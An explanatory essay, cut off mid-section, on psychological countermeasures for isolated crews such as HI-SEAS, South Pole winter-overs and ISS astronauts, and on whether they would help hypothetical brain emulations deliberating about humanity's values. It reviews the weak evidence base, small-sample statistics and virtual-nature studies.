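# Countermeasures for isolated crews and the design of virtual environments for emulated deliberators

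## What do isolated crews and emulated deliberators have in common?

An isolated crew is a small group of people who live cut off from the outside for weeks to years, as on a space station, at a polar station in winter or in a simulated space mission. Boredom, loneliness, poor sleep and quarrels are common in such crews. The agencies that send them out try to limit the harm with countermeasures. A countermeasure is any step before, during or after a mission that aims to prevent or reduce harm to a crew's health, mood, teamwork or performance. Examples include virtual-reality scenery, contact with home, varied work, careful selection and psychological support.

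Some much more speculative proposals, for settling what humanity should value in the long run, face a related problem. They rely on emulations, which are hypothetical computer models of particular people's brains, detailed enough to think and react as those people would. An emulated deliberator is an emulation whose task is to think about what humanity should value or do. It would live and work in a virtual deliberation environment, a simulated world with its own places, bodies, companions and rules, perhaps for what felt like years or centuries. Critics suspect that people in that position would break down or end up with values that nobody should trust.

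Nobody has ever emulated a human being, so there are no emulated crews to study. Any claim that a countermeasure would help emulated people is inferred from what happened to ordinary people.

### Life in an isolated crew

In January 2017 six people moved into a dome about eleven metres across on the slope of Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, and stayed for eight months. The University of Hawaii ran the project, HI-SEAS (Hawaii Space Exploration Analog and Simulation), with NASA funding, and the crew lived as though they were on Mars. They cooked mostly from dried and canned food and went outside only in mock spacesuits. Messages took twenty minutes each way, roughly as long as a radio signal takes to reach Mars when it is far from Earth, so a reply took at least forty minutes and phone conversations with home were impossible. Such a stay is called an analog mission. It reproduces on Earth some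 of the conditions of spaceflight, here confinement and delayed communication, but not others, such as weightlessness.

Isolation at Antarctic stations is less artificial. Crews who winter over stay through the months when nobody can arrive or leave. At the American station at the South Pole, the last aircraft usually leaves in February and the next arrives around the end of October. The sun does not rise for about half the year. In the middle of winter in 1999, the station's doctor, Jerri Nielsen, found a lump in her breast. She took a biopsy with her colleagues' help, treated herself with drugs that an aircraft dropped by parachute, and had to wait until October for a plane that could land.

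Five strains recur in these settings. The first is monotony, since the rooms, faces, meals and tasks hardly change. Companions are few, so a person who falls out with one of five colleagues loses a fifth of their company and cannot replace it. Family is far away, and a crew member may learn of an illness or a birth without being able to help or visit. Privacy is limited because walls are thin and everyone knows everyone's habits, and on research missions the crew also fill in questionnaires about their moods and each other. Finally, nobody can leave. This makes the other four strains worse, because people would probably bear a dull or quarrelsome household more easily if they could leave it next week.

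Crews differ most in whether they can leave. HI-SEAS volunteers always could, and in February 2018 one mission ended after four days, when one member went to hospital after an electric shock and another decided to withdraw. A doctor at the South Pole in June cannot choose to leave. Results from analog missions therefore come from people who knew, at some level, that they could stop.

### Emulation, speed-up and snapshots

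Calling something an emulation is a stronger claim than calling it a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any method. An emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail.

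Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. This difference matters for deliberation because the purpose is to learn what a person would conclude about questions they have never considered, in circumstances they have never faced.

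Software has some properties that people lack. As 80,000 Hours, in *Whole brain emulation*, points out, an emulation could run faster than a brain, and its owners could copy it. (80,000 Hours is an organisation that gives career advice.) The speed-up is the number of hours an emulation experiences for each hour that passes outside. Time as the emulation experiences it is subjective time, and the two are related by

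subjective time = speed-up × outside time.

At a speed-up of 1,000, an emulation lives about nineteen subjective years in one week of outside time, and ten thousand subjective years in ten years. At a speed-up of a million, ten thousand subjective years take less than four days. The speed-up can also be less than one, so that the emulation lives more slowly than the people watching it.

A snapshot is a saved state of an emulation that operators can restart or copy. Suppose they take one at the end of an emulated researcher's first week, and the researcher falls into despair in the third year. They could stop that run and restart from the snapshot. The restarted researcher would remember nothing after the first week and would be just as likely to despair unless something in the surroundings had changed. Copies made from the same snapshot start with identical memories and diverge as different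 things happen to them.

### Brain emulation in 2026

Brain emulation is a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly. They divide the job into recording what a brain does, mapping how it is wired, and using both sets of data to build a working model with a body. Mapping has progressed furthest. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026) announced a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the map has more than 166,000 neurons and that software engineers immediately got the model running the video game Doom.

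In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) explained that the fly in videos of virtual flies at play had not been "uploaded", although some people thought it had. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration had said that the system was overtrained on one song in the rhythm game and failed on others. The system also made little use of what the fly would see. The underlying difficulty is that a wiring map records how many connections run from one neuron to another but omits much of what a working model needs, including the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell. Researchers guess these values, borrow them from the literature or fit them to data. A 2024 model of the fly brain gave every neuron the same settings, yet it still produced a recognisable feeding response when the researchers switched on its sugar-sensing cells. This success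 was real but narrow, because most of the virtual brain had to stay silent for the model to work, and the model did not fly, socialise or learn (Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*).

Recording lags behind mapping even in tiny animals. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and the best recordings capture about half of them, for a few minutes, in a worm that cannot move.

The closest thing to a whole-brain model at human scale is a 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons, which a team at Fudan University in Shanghai ran on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. Schons reports that it ran at 1/120 of natural speed for about five minutes of brain time, or about ten hours of real time. At that speed, ten thousand subjective years would take 1.2 million years. The team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its members, at a resolution a million times too coarse to show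 a single cell, and gave each neuron between a tenth and a fifth of the connections a real neuron has. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) described a new plan at Stanford to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will spend five years collecting, and noted open questions about whether it is feasible or useful.

Schons's optimistic guess for a first human brain emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, with an error of twenty to fifty years. He expects AI to shorten this less than some readers might think, because so much of the work is handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. His forecast is for a generic human brain, assembled from many people's data, without any individual's memories or personality.

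An emulated deliberator would need more than that. The proposals require a particular person whose judgement others have some reason to trust. That person must also be able to learn, or giving them time to think would be pointless. Learning depends on the brain rewiring itself in response to its own activity. Schons lists this rewiring as one of the essential components of an emulation, and no existing model contains all the components he lists.

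### Why anyone would ask emulated people about values

Whoever builds a very capable AI system has to give it a goal, but nobody knows how to write down what people care about in a form that such a system could safely pursue without limit. Philosophers have argued for millennia over what that goal should be, and the people who worry most about AI expect to have only a few years to settle it. One way around this problem, which Bostrom calls indirect normativity, is to specify a procedure that would find the right goal and tell the system to pursue whatever the procedure would produce.

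In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to state one such procedure exactly. He first defined a particular person mathematically, as the simplest model that fits a record of their inputs and responses. He then imagined placing this person in a favourable hypothetical setting, with enormous computing power and no deadline. The values they finally settled on would become the AI's goal. The scheme is attractive because people under threat of catastrophe could leave the philosophy to someone safe from it. Christiano offered it as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a system pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

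The scheme is a definition, and nobody has to carry it out. It amounts to a program that would print the answer if it ran for an absurdly long time, and the AI would have to work out, as best it could, what the answer would be. One might suppose that the deliberator's state of mind then ceases to matter, since there may never be a deliberator. For the goal, it matters just as much. If the person in the definition would go mad in the second year, then the goal is whatever a person who went mad in the second year would go on to choose. (Whether anybody suffers is a separate question, and depends on whether someone runs the emulation or predicts it in great detail.)

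Christiano later mentioned a related worry that the hypothetical people in his 2012 scheme would live so differently from real ones that they might reach bad conclusions, though he considered this fairly minor. In later work he tried to define goals through people who go on living in the real world.

### Ten thousand years of thought

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, had a stronger version of the worry. He had noticed that colleagues spoke easily of letting "versions of yourself" think for ten thousand years, and that when he objected, they replied that designing a safe AI takes a lot of thinking anyway, so it could hardly matter who did it. Armstrong's answer was that two activities go by the name of thinking. Ten copies of him could spend a subjective week each on ten theorems and hand back proofs or counterexamples, and he saw little danger in that. A copy that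 spent ten thousand years on morality would be changing its own values as it went. He expected value drift, which is change in a person's values that comes from circumstances and not from reasons the person would accept. (Usage varies. A short Alignment Forum entry, *value drift*, applies the term to any change in values over time, personal growth included, and on that reading drift need not be a fault.)

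Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a good deal on decision theory and AI safety, doubted that drift needed solving in advance, because the deliberators could spend their first few years working out how to guard against it. But he thought a person thinking alone for even a few years would probably go crazy, so the designers would need a group and would have to get its social arrangements right at the start.

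Another participant suggested leaving these arrangements to the deliberators as well. Dai replied that somebody must decide beforehand who joins, how members may deal with one another, how the group reaches a single answer when its members disagree, and when it may change its own rules. A group that starts badly may go wrong before it has learned enough to repair itself. This seems right, and it limits how much of the problem anyone can postpone. The deliberators can revise the arrangements they live under, but by then those arrangements will have affected the people revising them.

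Armstrong then compared the simulation proposals to physical isolation, the condition of the crews in Antarctica and on Mauna Loa. He said everyone in the field would see the flaws in a plan to advance AI safety by locking the researchers in a house without internet for ten years and seeing what they came up with. When a plan includes the word "simulation", however, people start to think about it abstractly and become more willing to accept it. Real research has many institutions with different habits, feedback from the wider world, and a surrounding culture that anchors people's moral sense, and most of the simulation proposals remove all of these. He thought a simulation would probably be more alienating than the house, because its designers would have more power over the people inside. He was unsure how he would react to knowing that his mind, his emotions and even his tiredness could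 be manipulated. He still thought the idea could work with thorough planning, and that the planners should include many psychologists and some anthropologists.

Dai accepted much of this, agreeing that the social side was probably the hardest part and that a small group might not be enough. Someone else in the discussion imagined a virtual town with friends and family in it, for a team that had a week's lead over its rivals and needed five years to think, which implies a speed-up of about 260. But Dai argued that people may soon have to live in a real world that is itself alien and bad for stable values, and that a designed world might not need to be very good to be better than that. If so, the cautious course would be to move in early and improve the designed world from inside.

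Neither man offered data, though data could inform the questions they discussed. Dai's remark about solitude is a guess, and crew research cannot confirm it directly because crews are groups. That research is more relevant to his next point, about how a small group's initial membership and rules shape what follows. His argument about the outside world depends on how fast the real world deteriorates as a place to think, which studies of crews don't address. Armstrong's claim about the house is easier to examine because agencies have in effect built such a house several times, though for stays of months rather than the years he spoke of.

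### Which strains carry over, and two differences

If an emulation reacted as the original person would, psychological strains that affect the person should affect the emulation too. Physical harms, such as those from thin air or weightlessness, would arise only if the designers included them. If emulations do react this way, each of the five strains has a counterpart for them.

Monotony could be severe for someone who spends a few thousand years on a single question. The only companions would be those the designers had included. Family would be distant in an unfamiliar way, because at a speed-up of 1,000 an emulated father would live through nearly three years during one day of his daughter's life outside. Privacy might disappear, since whoever runs the computer could in principle read and alter anything in it, which no crew has ever had to live with. An emulation could leave the machine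 only if somebody had made that possible. 80,000 Hours raises a similar but more general doubt, that an emulation which began with human motives might not keep them in so strange an environment.

One large difference is that crews go home. The six people on Mauna Loa came out in September 2017, as they had known they would, to fresh food, their families and other company. Almost everything researchers know about isolation comes from people with a return date, and it is hard to tell how much that date helped them endure. An emulated deliberator might have nowhere to return to. The original person may still live in the deliberator's house and be married to the deliberator's spouse. At a speed-up of about 5,200 times, a deliberator who finished a century of work would also find that only a week had passed outside. Restarting from a snapshot would not replace going home, because the restarted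 person would not remember having been away.

The other difference, which favours the emulation, is that a simulated world need not be cramped. A dome or a space station is cramped because every cubic metre has to be built and heated, or launched. Ordinary home computers already draw convincing forests and coastlines for video games. Schons estimates that a human brain made of the simplest possible model neurons would need about 20,000 graphics processors and would still run slowly. Scenery would need trivial computing power by comparison, so designers could give their deliberators as much room as they liked. Emulated companions would need far more, because each one requires another brain's worth of computing.

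## How well tested are crew countermeasures, and when could a result carry over to an emulated mind?

Space programmes have used psychological countermeasures for decades but have done little to find out which ones work. In *Human behavior and performance in deep space exploration* (2023), Pagnini, Manzey and colleagues listed 23 that are or have been in use, from mindfulness training to surprise parcels from home. They found that hardly anyone had tried to test these countermeasures beyond a few initial studies, and they thought none should count as evidence-based without more research in space or on analog missions. The European Space Agency had invited them to write a white paper on what psychologists still need to learn before crews travel to the Moon and Mars, but left the content to them.

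The group cited a source for eleven of the 23 countermeasures. They cited none for private talks with a psychologist, calls to family, shared meals or celebrations, and their source for virtual scenery is a conference paper about training astronauts with simulators and virtual reality. They did not search the literature systematically, but relied on their own knowledge and argued until they agreed. A missing citation therefore doesn't prove that no study exists, though they would probably have known of a good trial if there had been one.

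NASA's own review is more confident about what the agency already does. Dev, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of Adverse Cognitive or Behavioral Changes and Psychiatric Disorders*, concluded that the current system appears to be effective, because astronauts have received few psychiatric diagnoses, none has had a behavioural emergency in flight, and many long missions have succeeded. They rightly call this evidence indirect. NASA chooses astronauts partly for their steadiness, and such people might have coped with much less help.

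The symptom counts have the same weakness. Flight records from 89 space shuttle missions contain 34 behavioural signs or symptoms, mostly anxiety and annoyance, or just under three per person-year in space. For the first forty expeditions to the International Space Station, the rate was 0.62, less than a quarter of the shuttle rate, and station crews had far more psychological support. But the station is also much roomier than the shuttle, and the lower figure comes from a later search of flight surgeons' records that left out the psychologists' files, so these numbers don't show how much the support contributed.

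Both reviews are more cautious about longer journeys. Pagnini and colleagues expected missions to the Moon to intensify familiar strains, but thought a Mars crew, with delayed messages and no way back in an emergency, would face different kinds of strain. Dev and colleagues say it is unknown how well present countermeasures would work on such missions. They cite a 2015 finding by NASA's inspector general that the agency had no validated strategy for any of the behavioural risks of a Mars mission, and they still list validated countermeasures among the gaps in NASA's knowledge. Part of the problem is practical, since current countermeasures depend on live conversation with Earth and regular deliveries, as Whiting and Whitmire point out in *Behavioral Medicine Risks and Mitigations in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme Environments*.

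### Why good tests are rare

Crews are small, so studies of them have few participants. *Effects of isolated, confined and extreme environments*, a 2025 review of research on the immune system, gives a median of six participants for studies in artificial habitats, 8.5 for space missions and 16 for natural settings such as polar stations. NASA already complained in its Apollo medical report that it could not separate the effects of spaceflight from ordinary differences between people. Van Puyvelde, van den Berg and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond the lab coat* that little has changed since, and that control groups have become common only recently.

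Most of what researchers know about a crew's mood comes from asking the crew, but tired, overworked people get sick of questionnaires. The baseline can also mislead, because an astronaut who fills in the first questionnaire during the frantic weeks before launch may seem calmer a month later regardless of any countermeasure.

Astronauts also have reasons to keep quiet about psychological problems. The Institute of Medicine's *Safe Passage* (2001) described a traditional reluctance to discuss them among people qualified to fly, and Dev and colleagues report that some astronauts still hold back information that might cost them a flight. They also note that payload specialists, who flew on the shuttle to run particular experiments, have reported more psychological difficulty than career astronauts. NASA's stricter selection and training of career astronauts may explain the difference, but payload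 specialists also had less to lose by being frank, because they rarely flew twice.

Promising anonymity hardly helps in a crew of six, where a job title is enough to identify someone. Van Puyvelde and colleagues warn that researchers may have to leave out logbook entries about the events that would explain their results. *Space exploration and lifestyle medicine*, a 2026 review, suggests also measuring bodily signs of stress, which are harder to control than answers on a form. But Van Puyvelde and colleagues criticise one study for measuring variations in heart rhythm with a consumer watch that earlier work had found inaccurate even on people at rest.

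Crews also usually receive several countermeasures together. *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress* describes HERA, a NASA habitat in Houston where volunteers live for 45 days. Each week, crew members have a private psychological conference, a medical conference and a family conference. If their morale holds up, any of the three might be the reason, or none of them.

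Experiments with a control group are possible on analog missions, where withholding one form of support endangers nobody. *Effects of Electroencephalogram Neurofeedback Intervention on Blood C-Reactive Protein Levels in Astronauts* (Hinca and Dornowski, 2024) describes a study of forty volunteers on two-week simulated Moon missions. Some trained daily with live readings of their own brain activity and the others did not. The difference between the two groups in a blood marker of inflammation was not statistically significant.

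Researchers more often test countermeasures in a laboratory. Sharp, Kelson and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence as Psychological Countermeasures in Space*, searched 3,390 records for tests of either technology's effect on mood in isolated settings. They found 19 studies, all of virtual reality, which were too varied to combine in one statistical analysis. Many tested people in ordinary laboratories. If people relax in a headset for fifteen minutes and then go home, we learn that the headset can relax people, but little about whether it would help in the fifth month of a winter-over.

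### Two crews of six

A simple experiment shows how much small numbers matter. Suppose one crew of six has a new countermeasure and another crew of six does without it. At the end everyone rates their mood from 0 to 100. Results on different scales are easier to compare if researchers divide the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individuals spread around their group's average:

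standardised difference = (average of crew A − average of crew B) ÷ standard deviation.

If the standard deviation is 10 points, a gap of 5 points is a standardised difference of 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A test "reliably detects" a difference if it would give a statistically significant result in at least 80% of repeated experiments, but in only 5% of experiments where the countermeasure has no effect.

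For large groups, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives an approximate rule that works out as

people needed in each group ≈ 15.7 ÷ (standardised difference)².

Halving the detectable difference therefore quadruples the number of people needed. The rule underestimates this difference for groups of fewer than about thirty. With six people in each group, it gives 1.6, while the exact calculation gives 1.8. The table also includes exact figures from *Comprehensive systems biology analysis of a 7-month cigarette smoke inhalation study*, an experiment on mice with groups of about this size, and from *Accuracy when inferential statistics are used as measurement tools*.

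| People in each group | Smallest difference reliably detected |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 26 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 0.5 |
| 393 | 0.2 |

A difference of 1.8 standard deviations is roughly the gap in height between men and women, and on the mood scale it would be 18 points. Few people would expect that from a headset or a parcel. If the countermeasure really raised mood by a medium 5 points, the experiment would detect the effect only about one time in eight. With twelve people, the observed gap has to reach about 13 points to count as significant, so a significant benefit would overstate the real one at least two and a half times.

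The twelve people lived in crews, so they aren't independent, although all of this assumes they are. If the commander and the doctor in the second crew fall out in week three, everybody's evenings get worse, and six low scores may reflect one quarrel. *Accounting for Context in Randomized Trials after Assignment* (Brown, Hedeker and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with the example of a programme that runs in one state while another state serves as the control. Even if researchers questioned 10,000 people in each state, they would in effect have a sample of two, because the states may have differed without the programme.

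With only one crew in each condition, researchers cannot estimate the crew effect from the data. If a fifth of the variation in mood came from which crew a person belonged to, an ordinary test that ignored this would give false positives in about 19% of experiments where the countermeasure did nothing, instead of 5%. Even researchers who knew the size of the crew effect in advance could reliably detect only differences of about 2.3 standard deviations or more. Bigger crews would hardly help, since even with a thousand people in each crew, researchers could not reliably detect differences much below 1.8 standard deviations.

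Studying more crews helps. The HERA study of social support pooled 64 people from five research campaigns, 52 of them from thirteen HERA missions. Van Puyvelde and colleagues recommend that agencies share data in this way, and they also recommend statistical models that account for crew membership and use earlier results. Researchers can also compare each person's responses under different conditions. In one simulation that Sharp and colleagues reviewed, crew members saw two virtual nature scenes three weeks apart, in an order that varied from person to person.

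A small study that finds no effect therefore does not show that a countermeasure is useless. *Limited musculoskeletal benefits of artificial gravity combined with cycling during bed rest*, a trial with eight people in each group, could support firm conclusions only about very large effects, and its authors did not rule out smaller ones. A striking success in one crew calls for similar caution.

### The transfer test

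If a countermeasure has done well in a good trial on real crews, four questions help to judge whether it would also work for emulated deliberators. These questions make up the transfer test.

1. Which lack or strain does the countermeasure relieve?
2. Would the simulated world contain that strain, or could its designers remove it at source?
3. Does the countermeasure act through bodily or social processes that the emulation and its world reproduce, such as sleep, light, exercise or touch?
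4. Could it push the deliberators' conclusions?

It is often hard to identify which strain a countermeasure relieves. A parcel from home may cheer an astronaut up because the food on board is dull, or because somebody took the trouble to pack it. In the first case a simulated kitchen would work just as well for an emulated mind, but in the second somebody would still have to make the effort. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations if they record only mood.

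Dev and colleagues cite a scheme by Kearney (2013) in which a countermeasure can reduce the stress in the surroundings, increase people's capacity to cope, or give them ways to recover. Crews depend heavily on coping and recovery because engineers can do little about the surroundings. In a virtual deliberation environment, where adding space would take almost no resources, some countermeasures might be unnecessary. Others address strains from the task itself or from the speed-up, which better surroundings would not relieve. Training could carry over more easily, because a person who learned to handle conflict before the scan should still know how afterwards if the emulation preserved what they learned.

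Light illustrates the third question. The sleep research that the Institute of Medicine reviewed suggested that crews on long missions would need brighter lighting than the shuttle's to keep their body clocks on a 24-hour day. A virtual sunrise could do this only if the emulation included the body clock and the pathway that carries light signals to it from the eye. Without a body clock, the emulation would have nothing to reset, but its sleep might go wrong in ways no crew has experienced. Similarly, a virtual body that only moves its legs would not necessarily give the emulation whatever a run gives a person through the heart, muscles and hormones. Company requires a companion with a mind, or at least one that the deliberator could keep treating as if it had a mind.

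The fourth question hardly arises for crews. A space agency that uses evening calls home to lift an astronaut's mood would not care if the calls also changed her views on ethics. But a deliberator is there to produce such views. If she becomes distressed while thinking about how much future suffering to accept, a counsellor might talk her out of it. The distress may have been only a symptom, or it may have been a reason that bears on her answer.

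### Would an emulation respond as a person does?

If a conversation with a friend calms a person, the same conversation should calm an emulation that reproduces the same internal causes. This argument for transfer seems sound, provided that the emulation includes every cause the countermeasure depends on and the simulated world supplies the same input.

Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues, in *Virtually Impossible*, doubt that anyone can meet such conditions soon. They criticize a research method in which scientists build virtual humans and experiment on them to learn about real ones. They argue that the method is valid only if the virtual and real humans are sufficiently alike in five respects: the mechanisms that select their actions, their bodies and surroundings, their evolutionary and personal histories, their society and culture, and their institutions. They accept that such a match may be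 possible in theory.

They argue from virtual humans to real ones, while transferring a countermeasure means arguing from real humans to virtual ones. A mismatch between the two weakens the argument in either direction. But an emulation would start with a large advantage over the virtual humans they discuss, which engineers have to construct from theories and data. If the copying worked, the emulation would inherit the scanned person's mechanisms and history. Designers would still have to build the other three, because no brain scan contains a functioning body, a town or a university.

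Their best illustration is a pocket watch. A few lines of code can draw a watch face whose hands turn at the right speeds, but the drawing cannot show what would happen if someone tightened the spring or dropped the watch in water. It also never needs winding. A language model trained on somebody's diary would resemble the drawing, whereas an emulation would be closer to a watch copied part by part. Even so, a copy that left out friction would keep excellent time for a week, and people would notice only later that it did not wear as the original did. Errors in how an emulation models slow processes, such as the long-term effects of stress hormones, might likewise appear only after subjective years, long after the designers had concluded that it behaved like the original.

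How much the body matters is partly a philosophical dispute. Kugele and colleagues assume that thinking depends fundamentally on having a body and acting in an environment. They reject the older view that the mind is an information processor. On that view, a good copy of the brain might keep a human psychology even in a world simulated in little detail. Exercise and light have to act through a body on either view. The dispute matters more for the general claim that emulated people would remain psychologically human for long stretches, and the engineering evidence that Kugele and colleagues cite is discouraging for that claim. Human skin has four kinds of receptor for pressure and stretching alone, while simulated worlds have been built almost entirely for vision. In a survey of 82 roboticists, many saw a large gap between simulators and reality. But this evidence dates from around the time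 of the language model GPT-3, and simulators have probably improved since.

Kugele and colleagues also give an example of isolation changing opinions, which bears on the fourth question of the transfer test. In the 1930s and 1940s, most students at Bennington College in Vermont came from wealthy, conservative families. Many quickly became liberal and stayed liberal for decades. Kugele and colleagues attribute this mainly to the college's distance from the students' home communities. It is less clear whether this was value drift, since some students may have heard better arguments at the college than at home. But nobody had to intend the change, and a virtual deliberation environment would be far more isolated than the college was.

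Greater fidelity would not remove every obstacle. An emulation would know, or could find out, that it was an emulation. If the original person would be horrified to wake up inside a computer, a faithful copy would be horrified too. Astronauts looking at a virtual forest also know that it is artificial, but they know they will probably walk in a real one at home again.

The people in crew studies are unusual as well. *Human social isolation and stress*, a 2024 review, examined six studies of space missions and simulations. All six recruited astronauts or cosmonauts, mostly healthy and highly educated men who had passed rigorous selection and accepted confinement as part of the job. Someone chosen for their moral judgement might need different help than these crews.

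The evidence also comes from comparatively short stays. Dev and colleagues count twelve people who have lived in space for close to a year or more, and the longest stay in an artificial habitat in the immune-system review lasted 520 days. A subjective century is about seventy times as long. Nobody knows whether the strain of isolation levels off, grows steadily or accelerates, even over the three years of a Mars mission. Journals from the International Space Station suggest that morale dips in the third quarter of a stay and recovers in the last, though researchers still dispute how general the pattern is. If it is real, it presumably depends on knowing when the stay will end, so it would not carry over to a deliberation with no fixed end. Crew results are therefore most useful for planning the first subjective year or so, and applying them to later years would mean extrapolating well beyond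 any crew's experience.

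## Does virtual nature help people on isolated stations?

A short session of virtual nature tends to leave isolated people somewhat calmer for a while. Researchers have hardly tested whether regular sessions would keep a crew well through a whole winter or a long mission.

The usual tool is a virtual-reality headset, which a crew member wears for about 15 minutes to visit a virtual beach or forest. Some scenes are 360-degree films, and others are computer-generated landscapes that the wearer can walk around in. *Why a VR headset on the ISS 'really makes a difference'*, on Space.com, describes a similar headset already in use on the International Space Station, which shows cycling routes on Earth to astronauts on an exercise bike. The Danish astronaut Andreas Mogensen had five routes to choose from and called riding them one of his favourite activities on board.

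### Why a forest might help

Most of this research draws on two theories from environmental psychology. According to attention restoration theory, which the psychologist Stephen Kaplan set out in a 1995 paper, concentrating takes effort and people's capacity for it runs down. They recover in places that hold their attention without effort, as waves on a beach do. These places also feel remote from everyday concerns, are extensive enough to seem like a world of their own, and suit what the person wants to do there.

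Roger Ulrich's stress recovery theory concerns emotion and bodily arousal. It holds that unthreatening natural scenes calm people quickly and largely automatically. The usual explanation is evolutionary. Neilson, Craig and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Biophilia Hypothesis Be Applied to Long-Duration Human Space Flight?*, describe the argument that open views, water and greenery once helped people find food and avoid predators, so a liking for such places could have become hereditary. They add that researchers do not fully agree on how nature reduces stress or improves thinking.

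Under the attention theory, part of the benefit depends on contrast, because a place can feel remote from everyday concerns only to someone who spends most of the day elsewhere. The stress theory does not require this contrast, a difference that matters a good deal for emulated deliberators.

### A beach after mental arithmetic

In *Relaxation with Immersive Natural Scenes Presented Using Virtual Reality*, Anderson, Mayer and colleagues (2017) tested virtual nature in a hospital laboratory. Eighteen people did two minutes of mental arithmetic while an experimenter watched them and called out the time left, then spent fifteen minutes watching a film in a headset. Each person did this three times, once with a film of empty classrooms, once with the Irish countryside and once with Australian beaches, in varying order.

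Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat and so roughly indicates arousal. By the end of the classroom film, it was roughly back to its resting level, at 0.32 microsiemens above. By the end of the two nature films, it was 0.59 and 0.52 microsiemens below. However, only the beach film differed significantly from the classroom film, and for the beach film participants also lay on a lounge chair near a heat lamp and heard music and the sound of the sea.

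The researchers also asked participants to rate ten pleasant and ten unpleasant emotions from 1 to 5, giving positive and negative mood scores from 10 to 50. Negative mood fell by just over one point after each nature film and by 0.4 after the classroom film. Only the drops after the nature films were statistically significant, but the scores did not differ significantly when Anderson and colleagues compared the films directly. The experiment therefore leaves open whether nature improved mood more than an empty classroom did. Positive mood did not rise in this experiment, but Li, Ding and colleagues (2023) pooled 26 publications in *Effects of immersion in a simulated natural environment on stress reduction* and found that simulated nature was associated with a more positive mood.

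Ten people preferred the Ireland film and eight preferred the beach film. Negative mood fell further after a person's favourite than after the other nature film, but skin conductance showed no such pattern. Participants ranked the films only at the end, so they may have preferred whichever film had relaxed them more.

### From the Arctic to the South Pole

Members of the same group then took headsets to three isolated settings and published the results as case studies in 2023. Forty-three people took part at a Canadian military base at Alert, in the high Arctic, and on two HI-SEAS missions in the dome on Mauna Loa. Those at Alert watched a scene of fifteen to twenty minutes at least once a week. According to Sharp and colleagues, participants found the nature scenes more restorative than the other scenes, but their mood did not differ significantly between scenes.

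The HI-SEAS crews, who spent up to a year in the dome, found the headset more useful than people at Alert did. At Alert, where up to 120 people shared a gym and a cinema, interest declined over time and people preferred other ways to relax. The need for virtual nature may grow with isolation, but the HI-SEAS crews also had far fewer other things to do and might have welcomed any new entertainment.

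Interviews with these crews suggest that this was part of the explanation. *Autonomous Psychological Support for Isolation and Confinement* (Lyons, Slaughenhaupt and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews held after missions of twelve and eight months, the second of which was the 2017 mission described earlier. The crews had received the headsets in the fourth month, along with a self-guided psychological programme. They had to watch every scene once and could then use the headset as they liked. Some found the scenes relaxing enough to fall asleep, but many wanted something other than relaxation. One person enjoyed a virtual flight because they could not take a real one for a year. Another valued a scene on the side of a tall building because it provoked fear, which life in the dome did not. City scenes appealed because they had people in them. Some crew members downloaded a bomb-disposal game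 that they could play together.

Lyons and colleagues concluded that attention restoration theory is only one way to understand what virtual reality does for isolated people. Their study covered an unusually long period, but it had no comparison group, and other researchers were testing similar systems on the same crews. A two-week simulation that Sharp and colleagues reviewed is consistent with that conclusion. Its five participants called the virtual nature boring and got more from interactive artistic scenes.

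*Virtual reality-based sensory stimulation preferences at Amundsen-Scott South Pole station in Antarctica* (Thoolen, Watson and colleagues, 2025) reports a more systematic study of preferences. Sessions used a headset or a laptop, showed nature or a city, lasted four or ten minutes, and came with or without temperature cues. At the end of their winter-over, 25 crew members tried the sixteen combinations. Overall they preferred longer sessions and natural scenes, but they differed enough that Thoolen and colleagues recommend a personal selection.

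This design avoided the problems of comparing two small crews, but because it only compared some sessions with others, it could not show whether a crew with headsets gets through the winter better than one without.

### Two attempts at a lasting benefit

Jiang, Foing and colleagues (2025), in *Twelve-Day Space Station Isolation Simulation*, came closer to testing virtual nature as a treatment. They randomly divided thirty people into two groups for twelve days. Both groups received conventional treatment for mild depression, and one also had virtual nature. That group improved more than the other on a questionnaire about anxiety and depression and on ratings of emotion. Scores on a third questionnaire, specifically about symptoms of depression, did not change markedly.

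This is encouraging but not strong evidence. With fifteen people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only large differences, of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. The comparison group had nothing in place of the headset sessions, so the benefit could have come from the novelty or from having something extra to do each day.

The other attempt took place on a United States Navy warship and added smells. In an earlier laboratory experiment with ten people, scented virtual nature had improved mood and reduced anxiety more than the same scenes without scent. In *The scent of serenity*, Abbott, Russell and colleagues (2026) recruited 29 sailors for a two-week voyage and assigned them to scented scenes, unscented scenes or a control group with no headset. Those with headsets had four fifteen-minute sessions in which they could explore a garden, a forest or a beach. For the scented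 group, a device one or two metres away released a matching scent whenever they entered certain areas, such as wet ground near a pond. Six sailors dropped out because of their duties, which left eight in the scented group, five in the unscented group and ten in the control group.

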